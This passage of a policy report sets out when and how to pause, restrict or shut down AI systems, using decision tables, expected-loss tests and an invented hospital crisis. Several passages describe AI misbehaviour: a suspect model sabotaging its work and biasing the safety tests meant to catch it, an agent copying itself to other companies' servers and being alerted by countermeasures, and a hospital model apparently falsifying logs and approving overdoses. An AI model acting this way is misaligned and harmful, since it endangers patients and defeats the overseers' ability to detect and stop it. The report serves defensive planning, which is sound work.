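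| Decision | Who a stop harms | How easily it is undone | Residual loss | Safer default | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a run whose agents can act on other systems | The developer, mainly through delay | Easily, from a checkpoint | Low for the run's own accidents, higher if rivals are training similar models | Pause the run and keep safety work going | The suspect model does the safety work, or a long halt would put a careless rival ahead |
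| Deployment: a new release | Few people, since nobody relies on it yet | Easily | Depends on what released models can already do | Wait for a fixed period | Defenders urgently need the model during an attack |
| Deployment: a model in use | Customers and the people they serve | The model can return quickly, but missed work or treatment may not be recoverable | Often high for misuse, low for a fault in the model itself | Narrow access or switch to a fallback | The feared harm is catastrophic or spreading, or the fault affects the customers who would keep access |
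| Escalation: a warning | Almost nobody | A correction can follow | High, since a warning stops nothing by itself | Warn at once | The suspect system can read the warning |
| Escalation: a broad measure | Everyone who shares the service or site | Slowly, and with some risk | High if copies run elsewhere | Try narrower measures first | Narrow measures would be too slow or would alert the system |

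Residual loss depends on what people fear. Stopping one model often does little to prevent misuse, because criminals can turn to another, but it removes most of the danger if the fear is a fault in the model itself, such as a tendency to sabotage its work. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that other models could do the same things, but that argument would not justify keeping a sabotaging model running.

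### Training: pause the run and keep safety work going

A developer should pause a hazardous training run, because pausing mostly just causes delay. It should continue its safety work on isolated systems, because somebody needs to find out what went wrong. Under this rule, OpenAI would have paused ExploitGym in June.

This default covers pauses of a few weeks. It doesn't settle whether a careful developer should stop alone for a year, because the danger from rivals, which Anthropic cited in February, might then outweigh the benefit of stopping.

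It can also fail in a short pause, if the suspect model has been doing the safety work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from aviation and other industries to an imaginary AI developer, based on what real developers have published. Agents at such a company write code, tests and documentation, which reviewers then use to judge later work. Over several months, a bias in the model can spread into the tests meant to catch it.

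Suppose the suspect model wrote half of the safety tests. If the developer pauses only the training run, it will rely partly on those tests to decide when to restart. It should set them aside until people, or a model it has better reason to trust, have rebuilt them. Much of the safety work would then also stop temporarily.

### Deployment: narrow access before withdrawing the model

When people already use a model, the developer should first restrict access or switch users to a fallback. It should withdraw the model completely only if the feared harm is catastrophic or spreading, because then even a small remaining danger can outweigh the harm of a full stop.

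Under this default, Anthropic would have sent Fable 5's coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days, and the Pentagon would have set earlier deadlines for Claude's less critical uses than for Maven. The default matters most for models that people have relied on for years, which was not the case for ChatGPT in Italy in 2023.

Narrowing access can protect the wrong people, though. In one of their hypothetical cases, O'Brien and colleagues have the company keep serving approved customers, such as emergency services, while it restricts everyone else. That is sensible when the danger comes from malicious users. But if a model has started to give subtly wrong answers about drug doses, the same restriction would take it away from students writing essays while hospitals kept using it.

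Faults like this are hard to notice. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse. For example, a lender's model might misjudge applicants from a new group of customers while every measure of availability looks normal. Even if the harm is neither catastrophic nor spreading, the customers with the most at stake should lose access to the model first, if they have an alternative.

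### Escalation: warn at once, but try narrow measures first

Staff who see a serious warning sign should report it immediately, and whoever receives the report should normally try narrow measures before broad ones. OpenAI's leaders didn't hear about the agents' message board in time to act on it. Amazon's jailbreak finding reached the White House quickly, but the government responded with a measure so broad that everyone lost access to two models.

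A report also needs a recipient who can act on it. Carlucci and colleagues found that published frameworks name somebody who can authorise wider use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can restrict it again. Companies may have such a person without saying so publicly. If a company has no such person, several people could receive a report at night and each assume that another will deal with it.

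Perez describes a better arrangement at California's oil refineries. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to give the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. An AI company or a hospital could do the same on every shift. It would have to check who was giving the order. In one documented case, an AI agent shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

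Trying narrow measures first is a mistake when the danger grows faster than people can test them. Suppose an agent is copying itself to other companies' servers, doubling the number of copies every half hour. Staff block its account, then revoke its passwords, then disconnect one data centre, and take two hours each time to learn that the measure has failed. One copy becomes 16 after two hours and 4,096 after six. The early attempts might also alert the agent. Taking all these measures at once, along with broader ones, would be better, even if some prove unnecessary.

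An immediate warning can backfire too, if the suspect system can read the company's messages. Staff should then telephone.

### Preparing for a stop

A stop does much less harm if people have prepared for it. Under a proposal called "safe fallback", regulators would require AI providers to prepare, much as hospitals must have backup power. For each important use, the provider and the customer would agree on what would replace the model, usually a weaker model they trust more or a system without AI.

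Suppose a developer learns that copies of its model are planning a cyberattack, and some customers use the same model to watch for intruders. The developer would:

1. notify those customers that it is switching them to the fallback;
2. send their requests to the weaker model at once, with the prompts adapted to suit it;
3. tighten its own monitoring, while customers bring in security experts to catch what the weaker model misses;
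4. restore the stronger model after finding and fixing the problem.

They would have tested these steps beforehand. The proposal largely leaves open what the fallback should be in each case, which is the hardest part.

*Beyond Training* (2026) says a provider should be able to limit the rate of requests, suspend one customer, retire a version, and close the whole service, all under documented procedures. It found that four vendors offer this only in part. Much of their documentation covers planned retirements, with advance notice and migration help that customers can't count on in an emergency.

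Customers have also begun to prepare for shutdowns. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that hospital groups now design an AI tool's kill switch before they launch the tool. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) argues that organisations in general need a plan for a shutdown.

A developer's fallback model doesn't help a customer that has to manage without any AI. Perez's proposed duty on hospitals, banks and utilities would cover that case, with regulators setting the minimum service separately for each sector.

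British financial rules offer a model for making such a duty testable. As Shelby explains, a firm must decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable and show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. A hospital might similarly have to show that it could assess every emergency patient within 15 minutes, without AI, for three days. It would need to run a drill, because a written plan would not show whether it still had enough nurses.

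Perez would also limit the irreversible actions an AI system can take before anyone can stop it. A bank could wait before settling certain transfers, and a hospital could keep deleted records recoverable. Both would store copies of essential records where the system can't reach them, and practise restoring them. Equipment controlled by an agent would have a manual stop that anyone nearby could use without a password. Delays can also be dangerous, so he would require them only where the potential harm justifies them.

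Carlucci and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would forbid any technical or operational dependency that prevents a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown. If one arises anyway, the developer would have to restore its ability to shut the system down before the AI does any more safety-relevant work.

This is reasonable for coding agents inside a developer, which is what they analysed. But suppose a hospital has dismissed the nurses who used to assess emergency patients and now uses a model instead. If it followed the rule literally, it would have to switch the model off immediately, which is the dangerous stop the rule is meant to prevent. It should instead stop giving the model new tasks and rebuild the manual service by a fixed date.

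The order of the steps also matters. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an abrupt stop can interrupt an agent after it has deleted something but before it has written the replacement, or leave files locked so that other programs can't use them. A tested sequence might prevent the agent from starting new jobs, save its logs where it can't reach them, finish or reverse the jobs in progress, and then shut it down. In an emergency, staff may have to shut it down first and repair the damage afterwards.

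The people involved should agree on the conditions for restarting before a crisis, while nobody knows whom they will favour. If a model has done harm because its abilities exceeded its safeguards, Carlucci and colleagues would keep it off until the developer had:

- audited everything the model did in that period;
- repaired the damage;
- shown that the safeguards match the abilities the model has demonstrated.

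A full audit could take months, so returning the model to service in stages is often more practical, starting with tasks where staff can check every result. The conditions for restarting should name who decides when to move to the next stage, and that person should not work for the company that profits from the restart. The conditions should also include a rule for what happens if the decision stalls, such as keeping the model at its current stage.

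### When the fallback has the same fault

Switching to a fallback model achieves little if that model has the same fault. An earlier version of the model is convenient because the customer's software already works with it, but the developer may have trained both versions on similar data with similar methods. A model from another company is less likely to share the fault.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests listing, for each model in use, the next-best models from a different provider, and measuring how much performance would drop after a switch. A bank would then know in advance how much accuracy it would lose. Any backup arrangement also needs its own security, legal and risk reviews, which take far too long to leave until a crisis.

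Let f be the chance that the fallback shares the fault, if the fault is real. Assuming no other source of the same harm, switching prevents only a fraction 1 − f of the loss on average, so it is worthwhile when

p(1 − f)L > C.

In the first section's example of a system with a fallback, the system had a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and switching did 10 units of harm. Switching is then worthwhile as long as f is below 50%, so a fallback can be useful without being completely independent.

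Even a separate safety system can fail. In 2017, according to Perez, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because the malware had accidentally triggered a shutdown. The most important services should have at least one fallback that works without software, such as a nurse with a paper form.

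### An excuse for never stopping

A developer that doesn't want to stop can invoke these exceptions every time. It can say that customers depend on the model, that a careless rival would overtake it, or that the world needs the model for defence. Each claim is sometimes true, and outsiders can rarely check it in time. Past incidents give little reason to trust developers, since nobody stopped the system in about four-fifths of those Perez studied.

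The developer may also have created the dependence itself. Suppose that stopping a model would do 50 units of harm, but only 10 if the developer had built a fallback. With a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000, stopping prevents 20 units of harm on average. By the test p(L − R) > C, the developer should stop if it built the fallback but may carry on if it didn't, so it benefits from having neglected to build one.

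In an emergency, officials should base the decision on all the harm the stop would do, including the 50 units, because ignoring those units would make patients suffer for the developer's neglect. They should penalise the developer separately for failing to prepare. Fines for failing a routine drill would probably work better than fines after a disaster, because a developer might reasonably bet that no disaster will happen.

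The burden of proof should usually fall on whoever wants to continue. A developer whose customers depend on its model would have to name those a halt would harm, explain why no fallback can serve them yet, and give a date by which one will. If it could do this for forty hospitals, those hospitals would keep using the model under supervision, and all other customers would switch to a fallback.

The other two excuses would also become narrower. Competition might justify refusing a year-long training halt, but not leaving a dangerous agent connected to the internet for another week. A developer that cited defence would have to identify urgent defensive work that existing models can't do.

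This burden could be set too high. Nobody can prove that a large model is harmless, so an official who demanded such proof would stop everything. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that after an unnecessary stop, people may be slower to order the next one or to comply with it. The developer should therefore have to prove that stopping would do harm, which it can document, rather than that the model is safe.

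Somebody outside the company has to judge this evidence, and customers can supply some of it. Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that identifies a serious incident must inform the system's provider first and the authorities afterwards. Perez proposes that the hospital inform both at the same time and have access to the provider's testing records. If the hospital produced credible evidence that the system should stop, the authorities would have to issue a reasoned decision within a set period. A hospital could also dispute a developer's claim that no hospital can manage without its model.

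Until that review is complete, a halt should be short and lapse unless somebody renews it. The US Clean Air Act offers a precedent, which Perez says lets the environmental regulator issue an order lasting up to sixty days when going to court is impracticable.

Permission to continue should expire too. If a developer gets 30 days to build a fallback and can renew that permission indefinitely, it never has to stop. A better rule would allow one renewal, and only if the fallback had already passed part of its test.

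These rules would make the exceptions much harder to abuse, but they rely on an authority that can inspect the developer and is willing to overrule it. Without such an authority, a cruder rule is probably safer: the developer stops at any credible sign of serious harm, unless stopping would directly injure people.

### A crisis in a hospital network

In this invented case, a network of six hospitals uses one AI model to draft discharge letters, check and correct prescriptions, and rank emergency patients by urgency. At 1 a.m. a pharmacist notices that the model has approved ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. The log records that she dismissed a warning, but she never saw one. The model may have falsified the log, but an intruder or a bug could also have caused the false entry.

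The network's head of security puts the chance of sabotage at 30%, and the chief medical officer puts it at 5%. The network had estimated in advance how many serious injuries to expect per 100 hours. Switching a job off is safer when the chance of sabotage is above the value in the last column.

| Job | Injuries if the model is sabotaging it | Injuries from switching it off | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
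| Discharge letters, which can wait | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Prescriptions, with a simple dose checker from another company | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Emergency ranking, with only the night nurses | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Emergency ranking, with extra nurses | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |

At 1:10 the pharmacist phones the duty manager instead of sending a message, because the model can read the network's messages. The manager calls the head of security, the chief medical officer and the developer.

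By 1:30 the two officials still disagree about sabotage, but both their estimates are above 2%, so they take the model off letters and prescriptions. Security staff revoke its permission to change records and copy the logs to storage it can't reach. Revoking the permission interrupts the model after it has deleted twelve medication orders but before it has written their replacements. Pharmacists restore the deleted orders from an offline copy.

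At 2:00 they turn to the emergency ranking. The break-even chance of 15% lies between their estimates, and neither concedes. The network's deadlock rule lets the model run for at most two more hours, with a nurse checking every patient it ranks as able to wait. The ranking will shut off at 4:00 unless both officials agree to extend it. Meanwhile, the duty manager calls in more nurses.

At 2:30 the developer offers the previous version of the model. Security staff test it on old prescriptions with known errors and reject it because it approves a similar overdose. Passing the test would have been weak evidence that it was safe, because sabotage might show up only rarely.

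The extra nurses arrive at 3:15, and the break-even chance falls to 2.5%. Even the chief medical officer's estimate is higher than that, so the officials switch off the ranking without settling which of them is right.

At 4:00 another hospital network reports the same kind of false log entry to the developer. Sabotage now looks much more likely, and the harm is spreading. The developer withdraws the model from its other hospitals, including those with only night nurses, because the chance of sabotage is well above 15%. One remote hospital has nobody on duty who can take over the ranking, so the developer leaves the model on there for one more hour while doctors check every ranking and ambulances begin taking new patients elsewhere.

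At 9:00 the network sends a report to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that has begun taking such reports from care providers (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Other hospitals can then look for the same fault in products built on the same model.

The network's contract sets the conditions for a restart. Outside testers have to identify the cause and check the repair. The model then returns to drafting letters, with staff reading each one, and resumes emergency ranking last, after a month without a serious error. Both officials have to approve each stage, and if they can't agree, the model stays at its current stage.

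If the alarm had been false, turning the model off would have meant some overtime, a few late letters and a slightly higher risk of injury for several hours. The network could turn it off with so little disruption only because it had kept paying for nurses it rarely needed. Without them, the chief medical officer would have had a good argument for leaving the model on at 3 a.m., and the same argument would have applied the next time.
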